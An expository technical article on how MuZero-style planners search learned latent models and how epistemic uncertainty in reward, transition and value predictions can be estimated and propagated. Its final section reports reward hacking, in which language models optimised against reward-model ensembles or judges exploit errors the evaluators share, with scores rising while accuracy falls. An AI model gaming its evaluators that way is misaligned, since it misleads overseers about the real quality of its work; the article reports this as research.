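# Propagating epistemic uncertainty through tree search over learned latent dynamics

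## How a MuZero-style planner works and what its uncertainty is about

MuZero is a planning algorithm that DeepMind introduced in 2019. A MuZero-style agent chooses each move by searching a tree of possible futures predicted by a neural network. The network is not given the rules of the game or the physics of the task. It learns from the agent's own past play, so its predictions can be badly wrong in situations the agent has rarely encountered. Uncertainty that comes from limited data, and that more data could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. Propagating it through the search means estimating the uncertainty of each prediction and combining the estimates along the branches of the tree. The agent then has a value for each available action and a measure of how well its data support that value. It can use the measure to seek out what it has not yet learned or to avoid it.

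Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without AlphaZero's perfect simulator of the rules. It also set a new state of the art across 57 Atari video games. The planner in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) still uses MuZero's formula to select actions inside its search tree.

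### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is zero until the final step, when it is +1, 0 or −1. In an Atari game, the rewards are the points scored during play, and the agent sees only the screen, which may not show the whole state.

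The agent's aim is a large total reward over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. MuZero uses 0.997 in Atari, so a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.74 of a point now. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect, on average, if it follows a given policy from there, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after first taking action a in state s. An agent with exact Q-values for the best policy would have no need to plan, since it could simply take the action with the highest one. MuZero has only estimates, and it searches in order to improve them.

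### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which Schrittwieser and colleagues train together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state, a learned vector that represents the current situation. For Atari games, it compresses the last 32 screen images, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions into a 6-by-6 grid of features. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f outputs a value v and a policy prior p, the learned action probabilities that steer the search. The parts of the network that output the reward, value and policy are called the reward head, value head and policy head.

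Applying g repeatedly, without any new observation, produces a latent rollout. The superscript k is the number of steps since the last observation. In the original MuZero, g is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same successor.

### One simulation, from the root to the backup

Before each real move, the agent runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly runs simulations to extend a tree of action sequences and averages the results. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The root of the tree is the latent state of the current observation. Each edge represents one action from one node and stores a visit count N, a mean value Q, a prior P, and the reward and next state that g predicted for it.

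A simulation begins with selection. From the root it descends the tree, and at each node it takes the action that maximises

$$\bar Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right).$$

This is the PUCT rule (predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees). The first term favours actions that have looked good so far. Q̄ is the mean value rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree, because raw game scores have no natural bounds. The second term favours actions with a high prior and few visits. With the published constants, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, the bracket stays close to 1.25 in searches of a few hundred simulations.

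Suppose a node has two actions and 16 visits. Action A has a mean value of 0.60, a prior of 0.7 and 13 visits. Action B has a mean value of 0.50, a prior of 0.3 and 3 visits. A scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and B scores 0.50 + 0.375 = 0.875, so the simulation takes B despite its lower mean.

When selection reaches an edge that no simulation has followed, the search expands the tree. It calls g once to get the new latent state and reward, adds the node, and calls f once to get the policy prior and the value. It uses that value to evaluate the leaf instead of playing the game out to the end. The agent rules out illegal actions only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can in principle follow an illegal move or continue past the end of the game. The design relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves little probability and to predict a constant value after the game ends.

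The last step is the backup, which passes the leaf's estimate up the path to the root. Starting from $G^l = v^l$ at a leaf of depth l, the search computes

$$G^{k-1} = r^k + \gamma G^k$$

for each step back, and averages $G^{k-1}$ into the Q-value of the edge for action $a^k$. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 1 and 0 along the path, and a leaf value of 5, the three edges receive 4.5, 5.05 and 4.545, from the deepest upwards. (Anyone implementing this should check the indices. The update formula in the MuZero paper credits the edge with $G^k$, which leaves out the edge's own reward.)

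After the last simulation, the agent samples its real action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the action's visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature. In Atari, $T$ falls from 1 to 0.25 over training, which makes the choice greedier. The Q-values affect this choice only by influencing the visit counts during the search.

### Training over K unrolled steps

The training procedure picks a moment t from a stored game and encodes the observations up to that moment. It then applies g for K steps, feeding in the actions that the agent actually took, and compares each prediction with a target:

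$$L(\theta)=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{policy}}(p^k,\pi_{t+k})+\ell_{\text{value}}(v^k,z_{t+k})+\ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k,u_{t+k})\right].$$

Each ℓ measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The reward target u is the observed reward, and the policy target π is the search's visit distribution at that point in the game. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's value estimate at the tenth step. The term with c penalizes large network weights. Because the search supplies the policy target and, in Atari, part of the value target, errors in the model can enter the targets it is trained on.

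This loss has no term that compares the unrolled latent state with the one h would produce from the later observation. Only rewards, values and policies shape a latent state, and two situations with the same predictions can share one. Some later variants tie latent states to observations more directly. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state and, in Atari, with a further loss that aligns unrolled latent states with encoded ones. The unrolled states still drifted from the real ones as rollouts grew longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 throughout, so the loss trains latent rollouts of at most five steps, but a search can go deeper.

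### Value equivalence

A model of this kind aims at something weaker than a copy of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the aim a precise form. Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma v(s')]$ be the result of looking one step ahead under policy π and scoring the next state with a function v. A model, written with a tilde, is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

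$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

How much freedom this leaves the model depends on the sets of policies and functions. In an environment with ten states, two actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that with two independent policies and four independent functions, the transition probabilities can vary in up to 120 dimensions. With ten independent functions, only the true model qualifies.

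*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) then dropped the arbitrary functions and required only that each policy in Π have the same value in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. For example, a model may give any dynamics to a part of the state that doesn't affect value, such as the background of an image. If the condition holds for all deterministic policies, an optimal policy in the model is still optimal in the environment. The paper also argues that minimising MuZero's loss minimises an upper bound on the error in this condition, but *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that the argument covers a simplified version of the loss.

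Two networks can therefore both be right and still use different latent vectors, so the distance between their latent states is little evidence of error until it is translated into differences in reward or value. The guarantee also requires agreement for every deterministic policy, but the agent has data only from the policies it has followed, and He and colleagues found that the model became less accurate as a policy moved away from those.

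### Limited data and real randomness

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove. It is easy to confuse with the epistemic kind because both make predictions miss. Consider a slot machine that pays 1 or nothing. One observer has seen five wins in ten pulls, another has seen 500 in 1,000. Both give the next pull an even chance, and for both the variance of the payout is 0.25. With θ as the machine's unknown win rate, that variance splits into two parts:

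$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\theta]).$$

The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. If all win rates were equally plausible at the outset, the epistemic part is about 0.019 for the first observer and 0.0002 for the second. This difference is not visible in the total. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to learned functions. It treats a prediction as a random variable that ranges over the answers consistent with the data, and takes the variance of that variable as the epistemic uncertainty.

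The reward and value heads of MuZero's Atari network output probabilities over 601 possible amounts, and the search uses only their mean. The spread of these probabilities is not a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, because training fits them to the returns in the data. Where data are plentiful, the spread approximates that of the returns, which is mostly aleatoric, and where data are absent, nothing constrains it.

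A deterministic model in a random environment has a different problem. Imagine an agent that opens a door, then grabs the prize if it sees one and runs if it sees a guard. In its records, "open, then grab" always ended well. A planner that predicts one future per action sequence will therefore predict, before the door is open, that opening and grabbing is safe. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this bias in MuZero and finds that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments, partly because its policy prior steers the search away from the misleading branch. More data of the same sort would not remove the bias, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty would miss it.

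*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero to handle environments that are random, partly hidden, or so complex that they look random to a finite agent. In a blog post of the same title, co-author Schrittwieser (2022) describes how the method splits each transition in two. The action leads deterministically to an afterstate, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The tree gains chance nodes, where the search samples an outcome according to learned probabilities instead of applying PUCT. During training, an encoder uses the observations that followed each transition to assign it one outcome from a fixed list of codes. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) counts five functions in the new model, compared with MuZero's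 three, and reports that it averages about 510,000 points in 2048, a game with random tiles.

The learned chance probabilities represent randomness in the game, as Schrittwieser's account of them shows. He reports that the model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, which has no chance element. With more data, the backgammon probabilities approach the true frequencies of the rolls rather than shrinking towards zero. In Go, the model can treat a single outcome as certain and still make a wrong prediction for a position unlike any in the training games. The network outputs chance probabilities in the same format for familiar and unfamiliar positions, without indicating how much data they are based on.

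A stochastic MuZero-style model may also misestimate the environment's randomness. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's loss, when applied to a stochastic model, contains an extra penalty equal to the variance of the model's predicted values. This penalty makes training favour models with too little randomness, however well the data cover the environment. They also proved that a deterministic model can be enough to predict one-step values correctly in a random environment, which helps explain why MuZero's original deterministic design works as often as it does.

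### Reward, transition and value

Epistemic uncertainty enters the backed-up return in three places. The first is the reward head, which may have been trained on too few examples of an action in similar situations. Its error at each step enters the return directly.

Errors in the transition are harder to detect because latent states have no training targets. If g produces a poor successor, every later reward prediction on that branch, and the value estimate at its end, is computed from the wrong input. These predictions may be accurate for the latent state the heads receive but misleading about the actions being evaluated, because those actions would not have led to that state.

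The value head carries the doubt about everything beyond the leaf. It learns from targets that themselves contain value estimates, so it inherits their uncertainty as well as its own lack of data. Oren and colleagues stress that this source remains even when the planner has a perfect model: AlphaZero knows the rules of Go exactly, yet learned its values from a limited number of games. (The policy head learns from limited data too, but its output only directs the search and never enters the return.)

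An estimate of these uncertainties is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the size and frequency of actual errors. If a planner attaches a standard deviation of 2 to each of a thousand value estimates, the root-mean-square error should be about 2, and about 900 of the true values should fall within their 90% intervals. Voelcker and colleagues use "calibrated" differently, to describe a loss function whose minimum is the correct model. A planner can tolerate some kinds of miscalibration. If every uncertainty estimate is too large by the same factor, reducing β, the weight on the uncertainty term in search, corrects the problem. But no single β can correct estimates that are about right one step ahead and far too small ten steps ahead.

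### What visit counts measure

Standard MCTS tracks none of this. Oren and colleagues note that it was designed for search with the true dynamics and without a learned value function. The original method estimated a leaf's value by playing on from the leaf in an exact simulator. The averages in the tree were then wrong only because the number of simulations was finite, and running more reduced the error. A visit count is a sensible measure of that error, and the second term of PUCT, like the exploration terms in the rules PUCT descends from, shrinks as the count rises.

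With a learned model, the visit count still measures search effort but no longer measures knowledge of the world. In the example above, action B received an extra 0.375 because the search had visited it only three times. Given the same prior, that bonus would be the same whether the agent had taken B ten thousand times in real play or never. Another thousand simulations through B would shrink the exploration term but not the model's error, because they query the same network. Oren and colleagues observe that the tree's values converge on those of the best policy in the learned model, and that the search may recommend arbitrarily bad actions where that model is inaccurate. The maximisation in PUCT makes this worse by drawing simulations towards actions whose values the model overestimates.

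The policy prior gives some protection against model error. He et al. found that it biases the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate, presumably because the agent has taken them often. But this protection is a side effect. It gives the agent no estimate of the model's uncertainty to act on, and it doesn't help when the prior favours a rarely tried action.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving in Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with, but in Atari the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. That is plausible, but the policy network may also have been close to optimal already, which He and colleagues mention as a possible reason why search at test time often adds little. Visit counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

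## Estimating uncertainty in the reward, transition and value heads

A planner that tracks uncertainty has to store an epistemic variance with every reward, transition and value that the network predicts in its tree. For a single reward or transition, the variance measures local uncertainty, which depends on how much data the agent has about one action in one kind of situation. For a value, the variance has to cover uncertainty about everything that could happen after the leaf. Some estimators capture local uncertainty well but capture none of the uncertainty about what happens after the leaf.

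### Full ensembles

The most direct approach is to train the whole network several times. An ensemble consists of several predictors that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and usually see the data in a different order. Where data are plentiful, the training targets pull all members towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, each member's answer still depends on its starting weights, and the answers spread out. For M members, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mean as the prediction and the average squared distance from it as the uncertainty:

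$$\mu(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

For a reward or a value, the uncertainty u is the variance of the predictions across ensemble members. Training each member on a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the stored data, can make the members more diverse. A sample as large as the data set contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member misses a different set of about 37%.

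Full ensembles suit all three outputs, but in a value-equivalent model each member learns its own latent coordinates, so only their rewards and values can be compared, not their latent states. A poor transition therefore shows up only indirectly, when the members predict different rewards and values after it. The search must also store one latent state per member at every node and call every member's dynamics and prediction functions at each expansion. With five members, a search of 50 simulations needs as many network calls as an ordinary search of 250.

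A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses idealised ensembles of infinitely wide networks, for which the outcome of training has an exact formula. In that limit, the variance across K + 1 members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. The variance estimate therefore has a relative standard deviation of about 71% with five members and 47% with ten, so one node can easily look twice as uncertain as another by chance.

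### Several heads on a shared trunk

Duplicating only the last layers takes less compute than duplicating the whole network. In a MuZero-style model, the heads take the latent state produced by a shared trunk as input, so extra reward or value heads add few weights and little search time. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot model with five prediction heads on a shared recurrent network. Each head starts training on its own bootstrap sample, and the variance of the heads' mean predictions determines when an imagined rollout should stop.

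Heads that share a trunk tend to become too similar. One remedy is to add a loss term that keeps each head's weights near their random starting point, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does with an ensemble of small heads that scores language models' answers. Another is a randomised prior, a fixed random network whose output is added to the head's. The trainable part learns to cancel this random output where there are data, but elsewhere the random output remains and keeps the heads' predictions different.

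Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the members differ in every layer instead. All members share a weight matrix W, and member k multiplies it, entry by entry, by the outer product of two small vectors of its own:

$$W_k = W\circ (v_k s_k^{\top}).$$

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, ten separate copies need 2.6 million weights. The shared version needs about 272,000, which is 4% more than a single copy. On a robot-control task, the shared version took 17.8 seconds per training epoch and used 0.97 GB of memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for a method with separate value networks. Weight sharing explains only part of that gap, because the slower method also samples unfamiliar actions during training.

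Sharing a trunk among ensemble heads makes their spread a less accurate estimate of error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a model of a four-legged robot's motion with five heads on one recurrent trunk. Each ensemble member shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads can disagree only about information that the trunk preserves. One step ahead, the mean squared error on held-out data was 7.6 times what the heads' spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for five independently trained networks. The spread therefore understated typical error by factors of about 2.8 and 1.6, respectively. These figures come from only four test trajectories. On twenty trajectories, independent training improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps ahead. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so Singh does not attribute the whole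 gain to independence.

A MuZero-style trunk may hide more than the robot's trunk did, because situations with the same predictions can share a latent state. If the dynamics function maps an unfamiliar position onto the latent state of a familiar one, every head receives a familiar input and the heads agree. Zanger and colleagues proved that heads on a shared trunk are statistically independent in infinitely wide networks, but the proof requires the trunk's features to stay fixed during training, and a MuZero-style trunk learns its features.

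Value heads can also understate uncertainty if they share a target. Suppose the agent has visited state A a thousand times, and A always leads to state B, beyond which the agent has never gone. The value target for A includes an estimate of B's value, which is a guess. If all the heads learn from the same target, they will all reproduce that guess, and their spread at A will be close to zero. For the spread at A to reflect uncertainty about B, each head needs a target built from its own estimate of B's value. MuZero's value target in Atari includes the search's value, which would be the same for every head, so if we added heads without changing the targets, their spread would mostly measure whether the agent has seen A.

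Some heads output a variance along with their mean. Like the spread of MuZero's reward and value outputs, this variance describes at best the noise in the data. In the robot model that Singh examined, it did not describe even that, because the training loss compared the target $y$ with a random sample from the predicted distribution. The expected value of that loss is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, so training shrinks the predicted noise whatever the real noise is.

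### Visit counts and hashed counts

In a small environment, the agent can count. If it has taken an action in a state n times, the mean of the observed rewards has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reward. Counting therefore gives a local uncertainty without any training. In their experiments with MuZero's latent model, Oren and colleagues used

$$\eta(s,a)=\frac{1}{C(s,a)+\epsilon},$$

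where C is the number of real visits and ε is a positive constant that keeps the score finite for an action the agent has never tried. With ε = 0.5, the score is 2 before the first visit, 0.67 after one visit and 0.095 after ten. One count serves both the reward and the transition, because each visit supplies data about both. The formula leaves out σ², so the builder has to choose a scale that makes the score comparable with rewards. Oren and colleagues' theory supplies an upper limit for actions without data: a reward between −r_max and r_max can have a variance of at most r_max².

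In a large environment almost every state is new, so exact visit counts are nearly all zero or one. Hashed counts group states by a short code and count visits to each code, so the choice of code determines which states count as new. Oren and colleagues had agents write programs in Subleq, a single-instruction language, with about a trillion possible states. One agent hashed the complete state. The other hashed only an example input and output, before and after running the program so far, so a change to the program counted as new only if it affected those values. On the harder of two tasks, the second agent found a correct program much earlier. The narrower code helped because it reflected what mattered for the task, which the experimenters knew in advance.

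Counts are hard to use below the root of a MuZero-style tree, where the planner has latent states but no observations. Oren and colleagues avoided the problem by running the environment's true simulator through the same imagined actions as the search, which gave the counter the true state at each node. This was a reasonable way to test the search with a reliable uncertainty signal, but a deployed agent would not have such a simulator. Their latent-model results on Deep Sea, an exploration benchmark, therefore do not show that an agent can get the same signal from latent states alone. Hashing the latent vectors would remove the need for a simulator, but the hash codes would change whenever training changed the representation, making old counts meaningless.

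### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the counter with a prediction task whose answer the builder already has. A target network g receives random weights and never trains. A predictor network u learns to reproduce the target's output on the states and actions that the agent has visited. The uncertainty signal is the remaining error, averaged over K outputs:

$$\epsilon^2(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\bigr)^2.$$

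The error in predicting a fixed network's output falls on familiar inputs and tends to stay high on unfamiliar ones. Unlike an exact visit count, this error generalises: it is low for a new state that closely resembles many visited ones. The method requires training one extra network and making two extra network calls at each node, however many outputs the networks have. The target is free of noise, so randomness in the environment's rewards does not keep the error high.

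RND had little theory behind it for years, until Zanger and colleagues showed that at infinite width, half the average squared error of an RND network with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. In their tests with small networks, ten training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between the two quantities shrank as the networks grew wider. It is not known whether the match holds in ordinary networks, which learn their own features. At infinite width, the ensemble variance depends on the training inputs but not on their rewards. RND therefore gives the same uncertainty to a constant reward and a wildly varying one after the same visits. It measures how new an input is, and the builder has to set the scale of the uncertainty.

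The choice of input matters as much for RND as for counts. Oren and colleagues trained RND only on real states and actions, then applied it to states predicted by a model that had learned to reconstruct the environment's state. The error was large for predicted states that resembled nothing in the data, so it also rose when the model drifted to implausible states. This approach does not apply directly to MuZero's latent states, which need not resemble observations.

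RND also stops at the next step. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) extends it to long-term value. The method again starts from a fixed random network g, but uses it to compute an artificial reward for each transition in the data. For g to be the correct value function for these rewards, they must satisfy

$$r_g = g(s,a)-\gamma\, g(s',a').$$

A second network learns a value function from the artificial rewards without copying g directly. It can recover g if the data cover the whole future that a policy leads to, but an error remains if part of that future is missing, even at states with plenty of data. The squared error therefore indicates uncertainty about value without requiring an ensemble.

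### Disagreement between latent transition predictors

Disagreement between transition predictors measures the spread of their predictions, whereas counts and RND treat an unfamiliar transition as uncertain whatever the model predicts for it. The method uses a single encoder and several small networks, each trained to predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. Because the networks share an encoder, their outputs use the same coordinates, and the formula for u in the section on full ensembles applies. Each node requires one call per predictor. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in recurrent latent models that learn to reconstruct observations, and finds that the disagreement can stop tracking the accumulated error of a long rollout.

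In those models, reconstruction gives latent distances some connection to the world. A value-equivalent model has no such anchor. Suppose two predictors place the next state at (0, 0) and (3, 4). The distance between them is 5, but if the value head returns 2.0 for both points and the reward is the same, the disagreement has no consequence for planning. Two other predictors might differ by only 0.1 and land on points that the value head scores at 2.0 and 6.0. A builder can translate the disagreement into the planner's own units by passing each predicted state through the value head and taking the standard deviation of

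$$\hat r_m+\gamma\,\hat v(\hat s'_m)$$

across the predictors, where r̂ₘ is the reward that goes with predictor m's transition. This takes an extra value-head call per predictor. It also relies on the value head being accurate at the predicted points, some of which may be far from anything in its training data.

The predictors also need targets, which MuZero's loss does not supply, so a builder has to add a term that compares their predictions with the encoding of the later observation. Even then, disagreement between the predictors tracks prediction error best when actions come from the task's own policy. In one family of latent models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error for those actions, and 0.03 for random ones.

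### A value-uncertainty head for leaves

Local estimates leave out the future beyond the leaf. Oren and colleagues cover it with an extra head, which learns value uncertainty in much the same way as the value head learns value. Its target is recursive:

$$u(s_t,a_t)=\eta(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^2\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,u(s_{t+1},a').$$

Here η is the local uncertainty from counts or RND, and the second term is the head's own estimate for the next state. The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². In the example with states A and B, the head can assign a high uncertainty to A even though A has been visited a thousand times, because the uncertainty at B enters A's target. The search then passes the leaf's value and uncertainty up to the root.

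This head is a learned function too, and its output can be wrong in exactly the places where the agent has no data. A low output there would hide the uncertainty that the planner most needs to see. Oren and colleagues therefore use the larger of two numbers:

$$\max\left(\hat u(s_t),\ \frac{\eta(s_t,\pi(s_t))}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

The novelty-based number estimates the total uncertainty by assuming that every later step is as unfamiliar as the current one. The planner uses the larger of this number and the head's output. With γ = 0.9, suppose the head outputs 0.3 at a state whose local uncertainty is 0.5. The novelty-based number is 0.5/(1 − 0.9²) = 2.63, so the planner uses 2.63. After many visits, the local uncertainty might fall to 0.01. The novelty-based number is then 0.05, and the planner uses the head's 0.3. This safeguard depends on the local estimate η. If η is too low at a new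 state, both numbers can be low.

### The implicit value ensemble

All the estimators so far add something to the agent. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed that an agent with one model and one value function already has several estimates of each state's value. It can ask the value head directly. It can also unroll the model for one step, add the predicted reward and ask the value head about the next state, or do the same after two steps, and so on. The estimate after k steps is

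$$\hat v^{\,k}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r^{\,i}+\gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s^{\,k}),$$

with actions from the agent's policy. (The sampling formula in the paper's main text leaves out one reward, while the version for action values in its appendix includes them all.) Filos and colleagues call the estimates for k = 0 to n an implicit value ensemble and use their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

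The reasoning relies on the Bellman equation, in which a state's true value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With the true model and the true value function, unrolling for any number of steps therefore gives the same value estimate. If the estimates differ, the model or the value function is wrong somewhere.

In an example without discounting, the value head gives 5.0 for the current state and 4.2, 3.6 and 2.8 for the next three latent states, and the model predicts rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The four estimates of the current state's value are 5.0, 1 + 4.2 = 5.2, 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6 and 1 + 0 + 0 + 2.8 = 3.8. Their mean is 4.65 and their standard deviation is 0.54. The value head's estimates fall from 4.2 to 2.8 over two steps in which the model predicts no reward, so the value head and the model cannot both be right. A planner that adds β times the standard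 deviation to the mean would score the state at 5.19 with β = 1 and at 4.11 with β = −1.

Filos and colleagues give two reasons why the estimates would differ more in unfamiliar states, even though they all come from the same parameters. First, each estimate combines the networks differently. For k = 0 only the value head matters, and the model contributes more as k grows. Second, in some agents, the value predictions at different depths learn from different targets. In a toy problem with ten training points on a line, they trained the estimates for k = 0 to 10 on identical targets. The estimates agreed at and around the training points but diverged elsewhere, so combining the networks differently was enough to make them diverge.

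A 5-by-5 grid world gave a similar result. The training data excluded all transitions to and from one corner cell, and the spread was higher for that cell than for visited ones. In a single run, the pattern of the spread with up to 20 unrolled steps resembled that of an explicit ensemble of value functions.

The larger test used Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels. Filos and colleagues trained Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-type model but no tree search, on five of the games with varying numbers of levels. They measured the spread of the estimates for k = 1 to 5 on training levels and on new ones, using three seeds. The spread was low on training levels and higher on new ones. As the number of training levels grew, the spread on new levels fell and the agent's scores there rose. An explicit ensemble of five value heads behaved similarly, though it was tested with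 only one seed.

This is good evidence that the spread responds to unfamiliar levels. It is weaker evidence about individual search nodes, because the test compared averages over sets of levels and did not check whether the states with the largest spread had the largest value errors. The agent's reward and value heads also had randomised priors to encourage diverse predictions in unvisited states. An ordinary MuZero-style network lacks these priors and might show a smaller difference.

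Filos and colleagues also used the spread to choose actions. In the Walker task, a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 1 point per step for walking, with a maximum of 1,000 per episode. They made rewards sparse by setting every reward below a threshold to zero. Their baseline was Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on imagined rollouts of a learned latent model. The other agents added online planning, and most of them added a bonus for uncertainty. The table gives mean returns over three runs.

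| Agent | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the implicit ensemble's mean, no bonus | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Planning with a bonus from an ensemble of models | 910 | 730 | 210 |
| Planning with a bonus from an explicit value ensemble | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Planning with a bonus from the implicit value ensemble | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |

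At the highest threshold, the implicit ensemble scored 330, the explicit value ensemble 280 and Dreamer 80. The standard errors were between 50 and 70, so the difference between the two ensembles could be noise. About half of the implicit ensemble's gain over Dreamer came from planning with the averaged estimates, which scored 210 without any bonus. Averaging also helped in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In MinAtar Breakout, an agent that learned from the mean of the estimates scored 22.0, against 13.8 for the one-step estimate alone and 4.2 for the five-step estimate.

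The implicit ensemble adds no parameters, and tree search already produces the rewards and values it needs at every node on a path. Filos and colleagues left combining it with MCTS to future work. In a tree, the estimates would have to follow the actions the search chose, so some of their spread could come from those actions being better or worse than the policy's. The same effect exists in a single sampled rollout, where an unlucky action lowers the longer-horizon estimates even if the model is exact. The effect was small in Procgen, where averaging over 100 action sequences instead of one changed the results only slightly.

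The more serious limit is that a model and a value function can agree and both be wrong. If an agent has never found a reward, for example, its model may predict zero reward everywhere and its value head zero value. The estimates then have no spread, even along a path to an undiscovered reward. Filos and colleagues point out that real data prevent such trivial solutions, but this protection does not extend beyond the data. Randomised priors help by making the networks less likely to agree by default.

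Training can also make the estimates agree without making them accurate. Dreamer trains its value function entirely on rollouts of its own model, which pushes the value function and the model towards consistency whether or not the model is right. MuZero's value targets in Atari have the same effect to a lesser degree. A small spread between the estimates is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, although a large spread does show that something is wrong.

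### Errors that every member shares

Explicit ensembles have a version of the same problem. Member k's error is $b+d_k$, where $b$ is the average error across members and the $d_k$ sum to zero. The ensemble's mean is therefore wrong by $b$, while the spread depends only on the $d_k$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that, for groups of models that score text, averaging cancels the part of the error that makes members disagree.

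If five members predict 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 and the true value is 2, the standard deviation is 0.14 but the error of the mean is 3. The spread indicates the error well only if the true value resembles one more draw from the same ensemble, and training members with the same architecture, data and method does not guarantee that. In the example of the door and the guard, an ensemble of deterministic models can agree on the wrong plan because every member learns from the same records. Singh makes the related point that the spread across models of one kind cannot estimate model inadequacy, which is the error that remains because that kind of model cannot represent the truth.

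Work on language models shows that optimising against an ensemble can exploit errors its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, and then optimised a language model's answers against them. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in the final stage of training. But the language model still found answers that exploited errors common to all members. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar outcome when several models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the judges' scores kept rising while accuracy fell.

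Tree search is also an optimiser, so if it avoids actions on which the ensemble members disagree, it will tend to select actions that they all overestimate. Greater independence between members reduces this problem, so separate networks are preferable to heads on one trunk when there is enough compute. Counts and RND avoid the problem because they do not depend on agreement about the reward or the value, but they give low uncertainty in any well-visited region, even if the model is too limited to predict it correctly.

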